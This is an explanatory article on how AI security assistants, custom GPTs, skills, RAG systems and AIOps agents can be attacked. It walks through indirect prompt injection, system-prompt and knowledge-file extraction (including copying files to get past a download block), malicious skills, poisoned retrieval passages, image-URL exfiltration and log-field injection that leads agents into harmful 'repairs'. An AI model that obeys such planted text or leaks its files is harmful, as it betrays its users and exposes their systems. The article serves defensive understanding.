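# Security Risks of AI Assistants Used in Web Application Security

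## What are these assistants, and why do they obey text they were only meant to read?

Web application security is the work of finding and fixing flaws in websites, and in the services behind them, before attackers exploit them. Much of this work is reading source code, bug reports, server logs and sites' responses to odd requests. Security teams now give a good part of that reading to assistants, which are products that run on a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some assistants only answer questions. Others also act through tools, which are outside programs that run a command or fetch a page when the model outputs a request. An assistant that chooses and carries out a series of such actions is an agent.

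Much of the text these assistants read comes from strangers, some of whom are attackers. An attacker who adds a sentence to that text may be able to change the model's conclusion or its next action. The seriousness of this risk depends on the kind of assistant, and there are five broad kinds.

| Assistant | What it reads | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Custom assistant (one that a team has set up with its own instructions, files and tools, such as a custom GPT) | Uploaded policies, old reports, users' questions | Answer; sometimes call outside services |
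| Code reviewer | Source code, bug reports, pull requests (changes that someone proposes to the code) | Comment, label, suggest fixes; sometimes run commands |
| Log and alert reader | Server logs, alerts, support tickets | Summarise and rank; sometimes close or escalate an alert |
| AI scanner | The pages and responses of a running web application | Log in, follow links, submit forms, send requests |
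| AI penetration tester | Responses from the target, output of its own tools | Run shell commands and exploits |

Permissions vary widely between installations, so the right-hand column is a rough guide. An older web scanner compares responses with known signatures of flaws and follows fixed rules about where to go next. In the type of AI scanner that PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* describes, a model interprets the text of each page and its output determines the next request. AI penetration testers go further and try to break in, with the owner's permission. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys about twenty of them. In PentestGPT, a person checks each generated action before it runs, while HackSynth runs commands in a shell without human review.

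### One sequence of tokens

An LLM takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. That sequence must contain everything the assistant needs to know about its current task. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant that reads logs whether anyone got into the admin panel overnight. OpenAI (2025) published Harmony, the exact layout that its gpt-oss models expect. In that layout, the task proceeds as follows.

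1. The orchestrator, the software that runs the model's decision loop, writes down the system prompt, which is the builder's standing instructions. A special token (number 200006 in the vocabulary) opens the message, the name of a role follows, token 200008 marks the start of the content and token 200007 closes it. Harmony's name for this role is "developer"; its separate "system" message holds settings such as the date.
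2. The orchestrator appends the analyst's question in the same wrapping, with the role "user".
3. The model continues the sequence with a tool call: the name of the log search, its arguments, and a token that signals a stop. The model runs nothing itself. The orchestrator picks up the call and performs the search.
4. The orchestrator appends the matching log lines as a message with the tool's name for its role. It then feeds the whole sequence back in, from the first instruction to the last log line, and the model carries on from there.

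In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an assistant fetches passages from a team's own document store, and these join the sequence in much the same way. By the end of step 4, a line that some visitor caused the web server to record is in the same sequence as the builder's rules, separated from them by a handful of marker tokens. OpenAI gives an order of priority for conflicts (system, developer, user, assistant, tool), but the format does not enforce it, so the model has to have learned it in training.

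### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its builder or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant, for example to get a public chatbot to reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the assistant will read while working for someone else, so the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant.

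Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection when chatbots were just gaining web search and plugins. They found that instructions hidden from a person viewing a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar reading it. They also described planting instructions in code repositories, emails and documents. The products they tested are now obsolete, but a code reviewer or scanner faces the same delivery routes today.

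The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. A developer who makes this mistake will see prompt injection as an embarrassment for other people and do nothing about it.

### Does the fault lie in the architecture?

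The usual explanation, that the transformer (the design behind most LLMs) cannot tell instructions from data, is roughly right. Taken literally, though, it claims too much, and this affects what a team can expect from a better model.

For each position in a sequence, a transformer's attention mechanism scores the other positions it can attend to and mixes in information from each according to its score. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) writes the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ as $a_{ij} = h_i^{\top} h_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the model's vectors for the two tokens and $d$ is their length. The formula has no term for where either token came from, so a word in a log line can influence the output by the same route as a word in the system prompt.

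The vectors could still carry a trace of origin. Each layer mixes in context, including the marker tokens, so a model could in principle learn to represent every log line as a log line. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They wrapped identical web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier, a "probe", to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text was always the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. Writing style outweighed the new label, and across four open models the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" less than 20 per cent.

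The same measurement predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent when the planted command registered least strongly as user text to 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. These results come from only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest models may keep roles apart better.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go for a proof that perfect prevention is impossible. One step concerns the lowest error rate that any method could reach in telling trusted from untrusted representations, when both are equally common:

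$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations are distributed identically and 1 when they never overlap. At 0.9, the best possible method of telling them apart still errs 5 per cent of the time. Raw token vectors overlap trivially, because "the" has the same vector wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues only assume that the deeper vectors, which already reflect context and matter more, also overlap, so the proof establishes less than it seems to. It also doesn't cover designs with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on attention, or an outside program that decides which tool calls go through. The remaining result, that an ordinary model comes with no guarantee of zero errors, is still useful.

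Changing the model's architecture can make these attacks much less successful, but it doesn't stop them all. In an ordinary model, a token starts from the same vector whether it is part of an instruction or part of a document. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees, so that instructions and data differ from the first layer on. They then fine-tuned small models on ordinary tasks, with no training against attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another.

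Training also greatly affects how likely a model is to obey planted instructions. When McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, put such instructions in tool output, one model resisted 5.4 per cent of the time and another 100 per cent, though as far as outsiders can tell they share the same basic design. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained a model on conflicts between roles and raised its robustness from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent against human attackers who adapted as they went.

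The architecture explains why nobody can promise immunity, and training largely determines how often a given model obeys text it was only meant to read. A perfect score on a fixed set of scenarios doesn't guarantee immunity, since a real attacker can rewrite the text and try again. If each attempt had a one per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63 per cent. An attacker can easily make that many attempts on a site with open comments.

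### What carries over from older web flaws

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a familiar web security flaw in which a site pastes a visitor's input into a database query and the database runs part of that input as a command. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The application sends the query with gaps for the visitor's input, and the database works out the structure of the command before filling them. It treats whatever goes into the gaps as data, so no input can become a command.

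There is no such fix for a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that the model doesn't separate data from instructions, because there is "only ever 'next token'". It doesn't process the instructions first and the values afterwards. David C considers it very possible that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated, as SQL injection can be. The hedge seems right, given work like *ASIDE*, but even a clean separation at the input would leave a difficulty that databases don't have. A visitor's surname never needs to change the structure of a query, whereas an AI scanner is only useful if the content of one page changes what it does next.

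In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) prefer to compare this problem to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script into a page and the visitor's browser runs it as if it were the site's own. Sites defend themselves by escaping the few characters that HTML treats as markup, but human language has no short list of dangerous characters. When they attacked an AI penetration tester, its software was already wrapping server responses in labels with instructions to treat them as data, and the agent followed the planted text anyway. An attacker can also imitate the closing label.

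PortSwigger likens the attack on scanners to cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a hostile page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request that the attacker has no right to send. An attacker can use a logged-in scanner's access in the same way. The standard CSRF defence, a secret value in each form that outside pages cannot read, does not stop this attack because the scanner loads the form itself, including the secret value.

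David C prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that someone with fewer rights may always be able to mislead. This is probably the most practical of these comparisons, because it shifts attention from cleaning the input to limiting what the helper can do.

### The three conditions for harm

A model that obeys a planted instruction can do damage only through the data and tools it has access to. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers sabotage. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of these in one session unless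 a person or another reliable check approves its actions.

If a scanner is logged in as an administrator and can submit forms, an attacker may get an account deleted by planting a comment on a page the scanner crawls. The same comment would achieve almost nothing if the scanner used a throwaway account on a test copy of the site.

The rule does not cover every attack. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the web security organisation OWASP, called both framings helpful but said that attacks have already worked with only two of the properties present. Meta also leaves out outcomes it considers less serious, such as false information in the agent's answer. That is a serious omission for security assistants. A log reader with no tools can only write summaries, but a planted line could get it to describe a break-in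 as routine maintenance. If the analyst then closes the alert, the attacker has succeeded. An assistant's verdict should therefore count as an action when people rely on it.

### Why security work is a hard case

An email assistant encounters an attack occasionally, but a penetration testing agent sent to examine a suspicious server has to read its opponent's text as part of the job. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath argue that existing guardrails, the checks that try to catch harmful inputs or actions, were developed for chatbots and rely on four assumptions: input channels are trusted, each interaction is a single exchange, a human is watching, and the output is only text. They point out that penetration testing agents violate all four, including the last, because their output goes straight into a shell.

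The content these assistants read also makes malicious instructions hard to recognize. A shell command in an invoice ought to be a warning sign for an accounting assistant, but security work routinely involves commands, encoded strings and exploit code. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, the agent found an encoded string on a page, treated it as evidence of a flaw and decoded it into a command that would have given the server control of the tester's machine. The agent prepared to run the command less than 20 seconds after first contact, and the researchers stepped in. Ye and colleagues observe that a model that learns to treat dangerous-looking patterns as suspect must also treat legitimate requests that look the same as suspect. That would be a nuisance in most jobs, but a penetration-testing assistant can't do its work if it avoids anything resembling an exploit.

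PortSwigger notes that scanners also often run inside the internal network, with logged-in sessions and access to services that outsiders cannot reach. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs, is a good remedy, but it helps less here than elsewhere because a scanner without an administrator's account cannot test the administrator's pages.

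## What can leak from a custom assistant, or be slipped into it, when it is built and shared?

A security team can set up its own assistant without writing software. The best-studied kind is the custom GPT, which a builder makes in ChatGPT by filling in a form. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the builder writes instructions that apply to every conversation and serve as the builder's part of the system prompt. The builder can also upload up to 20 files as knowledge, which the assistant draws on when it answers, and switch on Code Interpreter, which runs Python code in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Finally, the builder can connect either apps, which give access to services such as Slack, or actions, which call any outside service the builder defines.

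OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs. According to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*, most Enterprise workspaces will lose them on December 11, 2026, and creators are to move to plugins. A plugin combines connected apps with skills, which are reusable folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. Some builders can transfer their old instructions and knowledge. The leakage studies below all measured GPTs, so their exact rates may not apply to plugins, but a plugin's instructions still have to enter the model's input before the model can follow them.

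### Who can reach which part

On a personal account, a private GPT is open only to its builder. In a company workspace, the builder can invite particular colleagues. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists the wider sharing options: the whole workspace, anyone with the link, or the public GPT Store. Invited colleagues may also get permission to edit the GPT, or to inspect its configuration and duplicate it. Strangers using a public link or the Store can only chat with it. They see the name, the description and some example questions, but the platform doesn't show them the instructions or the files.

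A stranger's message to a custom assistant can trigger a call to a connected service, or get Code Interpreter to run code in the sandbox that holds the uploaded files. Builders can't read users' conversations, so they won't see anyone trying this.

System prompt extraction means getting a model to output its standing instructions. The simplest method is to ask it to repeat the text that came before the conversation. File leakage means getting it to reveal the contents of its knowledge files. Many builders would lose only some intellectual property this way, but a security team's instructions may list internal systems or explain which alerts to ignore. Its knowledge files may include penetration test reports, which describe attacks that worked, often with the affected addresses. They may also include source code, which an attacker can search for flaws without sending any requests to the site,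 or a list of unfixed flaws, which makes that search unnecessary.

### How often instructions leak

In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 custom GPTs, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by others, only weeks after custom GPTs were introduced. They first used OpenAI's programming interface to collect information about each GPT, including file names that the ordinary page didn't show. They then tried simple requests on each GPT, up to three times, and extracted the instructions of 210 (97.2 per cent) and files from all 24 that had any.

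Code execution made extraction easier. All six failures were among the 96 GPTs without Code Interpreter. Yu and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt, then popular online, that told the assistant to refuse requests for its instructions. Four of the researchers each had ten attempts to get past it. All four extracted the instructions with Code Interpreter on, but only one did with it off, on the ninth attempt. A similar prompt for protecting files failed against all four, with or without Code Interpreter. The trial was small, and a real attacker could make more than ten attempts.

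In the largest study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) collected 14,904 GPTs and used a script to send fixed requests for seven kinds of attack. They scored a smaller sample, because they took only 200 GPTs from each of the two catch-all categories. Their counts by category add up to about 4,650 GPTs, of which 4,318 (92.9 per cent) leaked their instructions. Among programming GPTs the rate was 95.3 per cent. They also conclude that over 95 per cent of custom GPTs lack adequate protection, but that figure includes tests such as whether a GPT will write a phishing email, which has little bearing on the safety of a team's files.

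When asked, resistant and vulnerable GPTs mostly named the same two base models, so Ogundoyin and colleagues attribute the difference in resistance to the builders' protective instructions. That may be right, but a model's answer about its own identity is poor evidence.

GPTs still leaked their instructions after it became possible to run them on GPT-5. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) attacked the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the Store. One basic request extracted the instructions of 77 of the 96 GPTs (80.2 per cent). They then tried twelve variations on the remaining 19. Well-known jailbreaks failed every time, but filling the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies worked on 16. This brought the total to 93 of 96, almost exactly the rate from 2023. Simple requests seem to work less often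 than they used to, but the three studies differ in their samples and number of attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### How the files get out

Outsiders cannot easily verify instructions extracted from a GPT, because they have no true copy for comparison and the model can invent some of the text. Files are easier to check. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic between the browser and OpenAI's servers. At the start of each conversation, the server sent the browser the titles, types and sizes of the knowledge files. When the assistant searched its knowledge, the server also sent the full text of the files it retrieved, smallest first, up to a total of roughly 100,000 tokens. This exposed the content of 55.3 per cent of the files in the GPTs they tested. No wording in the instructions could have prevented the leak, because it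 came from the software around the model.

Shen and colleagues could often download the original files too. Code Interpreter kept the uploads in a sandbox folder, and OpenAI blocked users from downloading them. The block didn't cover copies, so a user could have the assistant copy a file and then download the copy. In a random sample of 450 GPTs with knowledge files, this worked on 284 of the 296 that had Code Interpreter switched on and on none of the other 154. OpenAI acknowledged the report and may have closed this route by now. The downloads included internal forms from a listed company and training material for expensive certification exams, so builders evidently upload files they wouldn't publish.

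The researchers also used the recorded traffic to check the older method of simply asking a GPT about its files. The file titles in the answers were 84 per cent accurate with Code Interpreter and 65 per cent without it. Some GPTs listed only some of their files, and others listed files that didn't exist. Earlier leakage rates based on a model's own answers therefore probably include some made-up files.

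Defensive prompts also gave erratic results here. Shen and colleagues combined three of them with three ordinary system prompts and tried to download test files. One defensive prompt blocked every download when used alone, but none when combined with any of the system prompts. Another worked only with one particular system prompt. The most explicit, which forbade both downloading and copying, worked best, but a quarter of the downloads still succeeded when it was combined with one of the system prompts. A builder can test a defensive prompt before relying on it, but the result holds only for that exact text on that model, and OpenAI automatically switches GPTs to a similar model when it retires the old one.

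### What an outside service receives

Suppose an analyst asks a GPT whether the company's billing portal, which still runs version 2.3 of a web framework, has a known flaw. The GPT has an action for looking up vulnerabilities. As Wu and colleagues explain, the builder has supplied a schema, a machine-readable description of the service's functions and the parameters each accepts. The model's tool call names one of these functions and fills in its parameters, and the platform sends the values to the service.

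If the schema has fields only for a product and a version, the service's operator learns that somebody is interested in version 2.3. If it has a single free-text field, the model may well put the whole question in it, and the operator then learns which portal runs old software and that nobody has updated it.

Depending on the setup, ChatGPT may ask the user for approval before a GPT's action sends data to an outside service. OpenAI doesn't audit or control what the service does with the data afterwards. A public GPT with actions must link to a privacy policy, but a policy doesn't stop anyone from keeping the data. Builders can't read conversations directly, but they choose which service an action calls, and it can be their own server. A team that uses a stranger's security GPT should assume that the stranger can read whatever the action sends.

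### Hostile instructions in a skill

A skill can also bring an attacker's text into the assistant. It is a folder containing a main file, SKILL.md, and often scripts and reference documents. According to *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the system prompt at first contains only the skill's name, its location and a short description, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task appears to match.

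An attacker could publish a useful skill for formatting penetration test reports and add one line telling the agent to back up each finished report to a certain server. The user who installs the skill will probably never read that line. Marking data apart from instructions, as *ASIDE* (Zverev et al.) does, doesn't help, because everything in a skill is supposed to be an instruction. The agent would have to work out which instructions are harmful, and a backup may be legitimate if the company owns the server. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes skills from a public marketplace that similarly disguise credential theft as authentication setup.

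Schmotz and colleagues built their benchmark from 23 skills and 202 pairings of a planted instruction with an ordinary task. In 76 pairings, the instruction was one no agent should ever follow, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. In the other 126, the instruction, like the backup line, could be harmful or harmless depending on the circumstances. The researchers ran the tasks in three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI), mostly with models from late 2025.

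The success rate of the plainly harmful instructions ranged from 8.5 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The ambiguous ones succeeded between 41 and 79 per cent of the time when the agent had no policy. It is hard to call all of those cases failures by the agent, since nothing told it that the backup was forbidden. The runs with an explicit warning in the system prompt are better evidence. Averaged over three models, the warning reduced the success rate from 46.8 to 26.1 per cent. When the attacker also controlled a sentence of the skill's short description, the rate with the warning was 43.7 per cent.

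Hiding the harmful part in a script raised the attack success rate for the ambiguous instructions from 53.8 to 71.8 per cent, in many cases because the agent ran the script without checking it. Schmotz and colleagues also had models screen skills before installation. The models caught most of the tampered skills and passed 88 to 99 per cent of the clean ones, but many also rejected skills whose extra step the organisation had expressly authorised. The newest models may do better than those in the benchmark, but the planted instructions were simple, and a real attacker could tailor them to one model and one task.

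Estimates of how many published skills are malicious differ more than a hundredfold, largely because they count different things. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16 per cent. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a study that found security vulnerabilities in 26.1 per cent of 31,132 skills, but warns that such scans produce many false positives. The low figure is probably closer to the average risk, but the risk can be much higher in a particular marketplace. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that a single campaign planted over 800 malicious skills in the marketplace ClawHub, roughly a fifth of all skills there.

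Marketplace checks miss some malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to run security checks. ChatGPT also scans uploaded skills and can block them, but OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* tells users not to substitute the scan for their own review. Given the results of Schmotz and colleagues, that review has to cover the scripts and the short description as well as the main file. Knowledge files from outside sources need the same scrutiny because they can also contain instructions.

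### What the builder should assume

Builders should assume that every user of a custom assistant can read its instructions and files. A public assistant should therefore not contain test reports, private source code or lists of unfixed flaws, even if its instructions forbid disclosing them. Passwords and access keys should be kept out of private assistants too, because a later change to the sharing setting would expose them. Switching off Code Interpreter is worthwhile if the assistant doesn't need it, but the model can still quote from the files.

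If the assistant needs sensitive documents, the team should leave them in the system that already controls access to them and have each user connect through their own account. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can't use an app to reach content that the app's connection isn't permitted to access. With individual sign-in, a trainee who asks about unfixed flaws therefore gets only what they could already open. If an administrator instead sets up one shared connection with broad access, the trainee may be able to read everything that connection can reach.

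## How can a retrieved document or log line steer a security assistant?

Anyone who can get a page into a security team's document store has some influence over the assistant's answers. The store may hold vendor advisories, public write-ups of flaws and tickets from customers. Individual sign-in limits which of these documents a user can read, but not who can write them. Server logs are even easier to reach, because visitors can add text to them by sending requests.

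### From a question to an answer

A typical RAG system works in five steps.

1. Software splits each document into passages, often of a hundred words or so.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages about similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When a user asks a question, the software converts it into a vector too.
4. The software compares the question's vector $q$ with each passage's vector $d$. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

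$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

5. The software takes the $k$ passages with the highest scores (the "top k") and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes the answer.

The score in step 4 reflects only a passage's subject matter. A false passage about a flaw can score as high as a true one, regardless of who wrote it.

### The two conditions for a poisoned document

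*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) describes two conditions a planted text must meet to control an answer. It must rank among the top k results for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer when the model reads it (the generation condition).

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question ranks very high but contains no answer, while a persuasive false paragraph may rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, $P = S \oplus I$. The first piece, $S$, makes the text rank high. An attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval software can use the target question as $S$. The second piece, $I$, is a false passage of about 30 words written by GPT-4. The researchers kept a passage if a model that read only that passage gave the false answer, which took fewer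 than three attempts on average.

The researchers tried this on three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions per collection and five planted texts per question. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the attack succeeded 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively. On the smallest collection, planting only the question worked 3 per cent of the time, and planting only the false passage 69 per cent. The planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so a team that spot-checks its assistant would probably not notice the attack.

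These rates come from a setup that strongly favoured the attacker. The software retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually received only false ones. When Zou and colleagues varied the mix, one poisoned passage among the five still produced the attacker's answer 44 to 54 per cent of the time, and three produced it 78 to 84 per cent of the time.

Simple defences did little. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on the smallest collection from 97 to 87 per cent. Removing duplicates had no effect because the planted texts all differed. Even when the system retrieved 50 passages, with about nine genuine ones for each planted one, the attack still succeeded 41 per cent of the time on one collection.

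*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question, fewer than earlier attacks needed, and reports better results. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Zhang and colleagues tested thirteen poisoning attacks against seven defences and found a range of RAG designs broadly susceptible.

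All of this evidence comes from general RAG systems. Zou and colleagues tested models from 2023 on questions such as who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*. This evidence establishes the mechanism, but the success rates may be quite different for a security tool with a current model.

### A planted page about a framework flaw

Suppose a team's assistant uses advisories, tickets and public write-ups to answer questions. An analyst asks whether attackers can exploit React2Shell, a maximum-severity flaw in React Server Components, against the company's Next.js online shop. An attacker has published a write-up falsely claiming that a CSRF check in Next.js blocks the attack, and the team's software has collected it along with genuine ones.

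Real embedding vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the ranking. Let the question's vector be (2, 2, 1), which has magnitude 3.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted write-up | (7, 4, 4) | 0.96 |
| Vendor's advisory | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 |
| Genuine write-up | (8, 4, 1) | 0.93 |
| Ticket about upgrading the shop | (6, 2, 3) | 0.90 |
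| Hosting company's advisory | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| Ticket with a colleague's test result | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 |

For the vendor's advisory, the calculation is (2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2) / (3×7) = 20/21, or 0.95. The planted page ranks first because it opens with the names of the flaw and the framework, followed by the question any worried customer would ask. The attacker could guess all of that without seeing the analyst's wording.

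With $k = 5$, the planted page also pushes out the colleague's ticket, which records that the exploit worked on a test copy of the shop. The ticket scores low because it is written in the team's shorthand, but it is the only passage that directly refutes the false claim. The vendor's advisory lists the framework as vulnerable and doesn't mention a CSRF check, so the planted page seems to add a detail to it. If the model accepts that detail, it may tell the analyst that the shop is safe and the update can wait.

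### Do newer models accept false write-ups?

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested nearly this case on a security agent that searched 8,651 write-ups. Each false write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce, and none gave the model an instruction. Some penetration testing agents use retrieval in a similar way. AutoPentester, for example, looks up earlier attack strategies to guide its commands (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath).

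The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, rejected false claims about three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell. It accepted false claims about seven of the eight flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. For React2Shell, one of the seven, the false claim was about a made-up CSRF check in Next.js. The eighth flaw was in the Redis database. An earlier model had accepted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about Redis to reject it. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted the false claim in all nine hacking exercises the researchers gave them.

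Park and colleagues think the outcome depends on what evidence the agent has for checking a claim:

- If the source code in front of the agent contradicts the claim, the agent rejects it.
- If only general knowledge can settle the matter, the result depends on the model.
- If the claim concerns how outside software behaves when it runs, and the model has no reliable knowledge of that, the agent accepts it.

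None of the agents tried to check the software's exact version or test its behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers sorted the real flaws into these groups partly by whether the agent had accepted the claim, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. In some runs the researchers gave the false write-up directly to the agent, and in others they withheld correct write-ups that would have competed with it. This reasonably approximates the first days after a flaw becomes public, when little reliable material exists. A newer model will probably know about React2Shell from its training, but it will have the same difficulty with flaws disclosed after that training.

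When Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't, its acceptance of false information fell from 100 per cent to roughly zero in five exercises. The agent had source code to consult in those exercises, though, and the instruction can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. Comparing several sources also reduced acceptance, provided some of them were correct. The researchers didn't test either defence against an attacker who adapts, for instance by publishing several false pages that agree with each other.

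In the React2Shell example, an assistant with this instruction should report the CSRF check as an unverified claim from a single page. That is more useful than "the shop is safe" because the analyst knows what to test.

### Planted instructions and leaks through the display

An attacker can also put an instruction in the planted page. In *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, Guy (2026) used a planted page in a knowledge base to get an agent to run a shell command and send the output to a web address. Instructions that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at first on Sonnet 4.6, which warned the user about them. After automated rewording, one version worked 90 per cent of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and another worked every time.

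An assistant without any tools can still leak data through the application that displays its answers. Many chat applications load images whose addresses appear in the model's answer. The planted page can contain instructions to include an image from the attacker's server and to put private data, such as the name of an unpatched machine, in the image's address. The analyst's browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and the attacker finds the data in the server's log. A link can carry data in the same way, but the analyst has to click it.

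The builder can close the image route by having the application block images from outside addresses. Showing each link's full destination also helps, though people don't always read it. Neither measure helps against false answers, nor does a filter that looks for instructions, since a page can be wrong without containing any.

### Ranking sources by credibility

False pages are a particular problem for threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods and tools. Much of it is new, and attackers can easily imitate the style of a genuine report. Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. According to *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), real reports often mention other groups and attacks in passing, which models confuse with the main subject.

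Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, tried judging the source instead of the text. Their method adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Security reports seldom cite each other, so a model compares pairs of documents and the software adds a link wherever a later document continues the discussion in an earlier one. Each document $i$ then gets an authority score:

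$$\alpha(d_i)=\frac{1-\beta}{n}+\beta\sum_{j}\frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_{m} w_{jm}}\,\alpha(d_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from document $j$ to document $i$, and $\beta$ is 0.85. A document gains authority when documents with high authority link to it. Jia and colleagues then lower the scores of old documents and raise the scores of documents whose authors have a good record. For each question, the software uses similarity to retrieve twice as many passages as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest authority.

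The test used five questions about known hacking groups, with false reports planted about each. The assistant answered four correctly. For example, it linked the group Cozy Bear to Russia although the planted reports said China, because the highest-scoring genuine source scored 0.92 and the highest-scoring planted one scored 0.31. It gave no answer to the fifth question, for which the search had returned only planted passages.

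Five questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and at least some of these groups have Wikipedia articles that other documents support, while a flaw disclosed this morning has no such article or supporting documents. Jia and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the scoring. An attacker who does could publish several pages that build on each other. The method is promising for established subjects but seems weakest for new threats, when analysts most need outside reports.

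### How a visitor writes into the log

An attacker can put text in a log more reliably than in a document store, where they have to publish something and hope that the team's software collects it. A web server typically records the URL a visitor requested, the browser name in the User-Agent header and the previous page's address in the Referer header. An application may also record the username from a failed login. The visitor can put any text in any of these fields. Error messages are especially useful to an attacker because developers want them to include the input that caused the error.

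In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) used this to attack AIOps agents, which diagnose faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. These agents read telemetry, meaning logs, performance measurements and records of how requests moved through the system.

1. The attacker examines the public site and chooses a harmful "repair", such as going back to an old version of a database with a known flaw.
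2. A program collects the site's pages and forms and sends malformed requests to them, with the attacker's text in every field it can change. It also requests pages that don't exist, because servers usually log those errors.
3. The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent. In the experiments, the threshold was more than 100 errors in 60 seconds.
4. The agent searches the telemetry for a cause and finds the attacker's text, which blames the errors on a plausible fault and names the harmful repair as the remedy.
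5. The agent recommends or performs the repair, and the attacker exploits the weakened system.

The agent's job is to find a diagnosis and a remedy. The attacker's text contains both, so the agent can follow it without abandoning its task.

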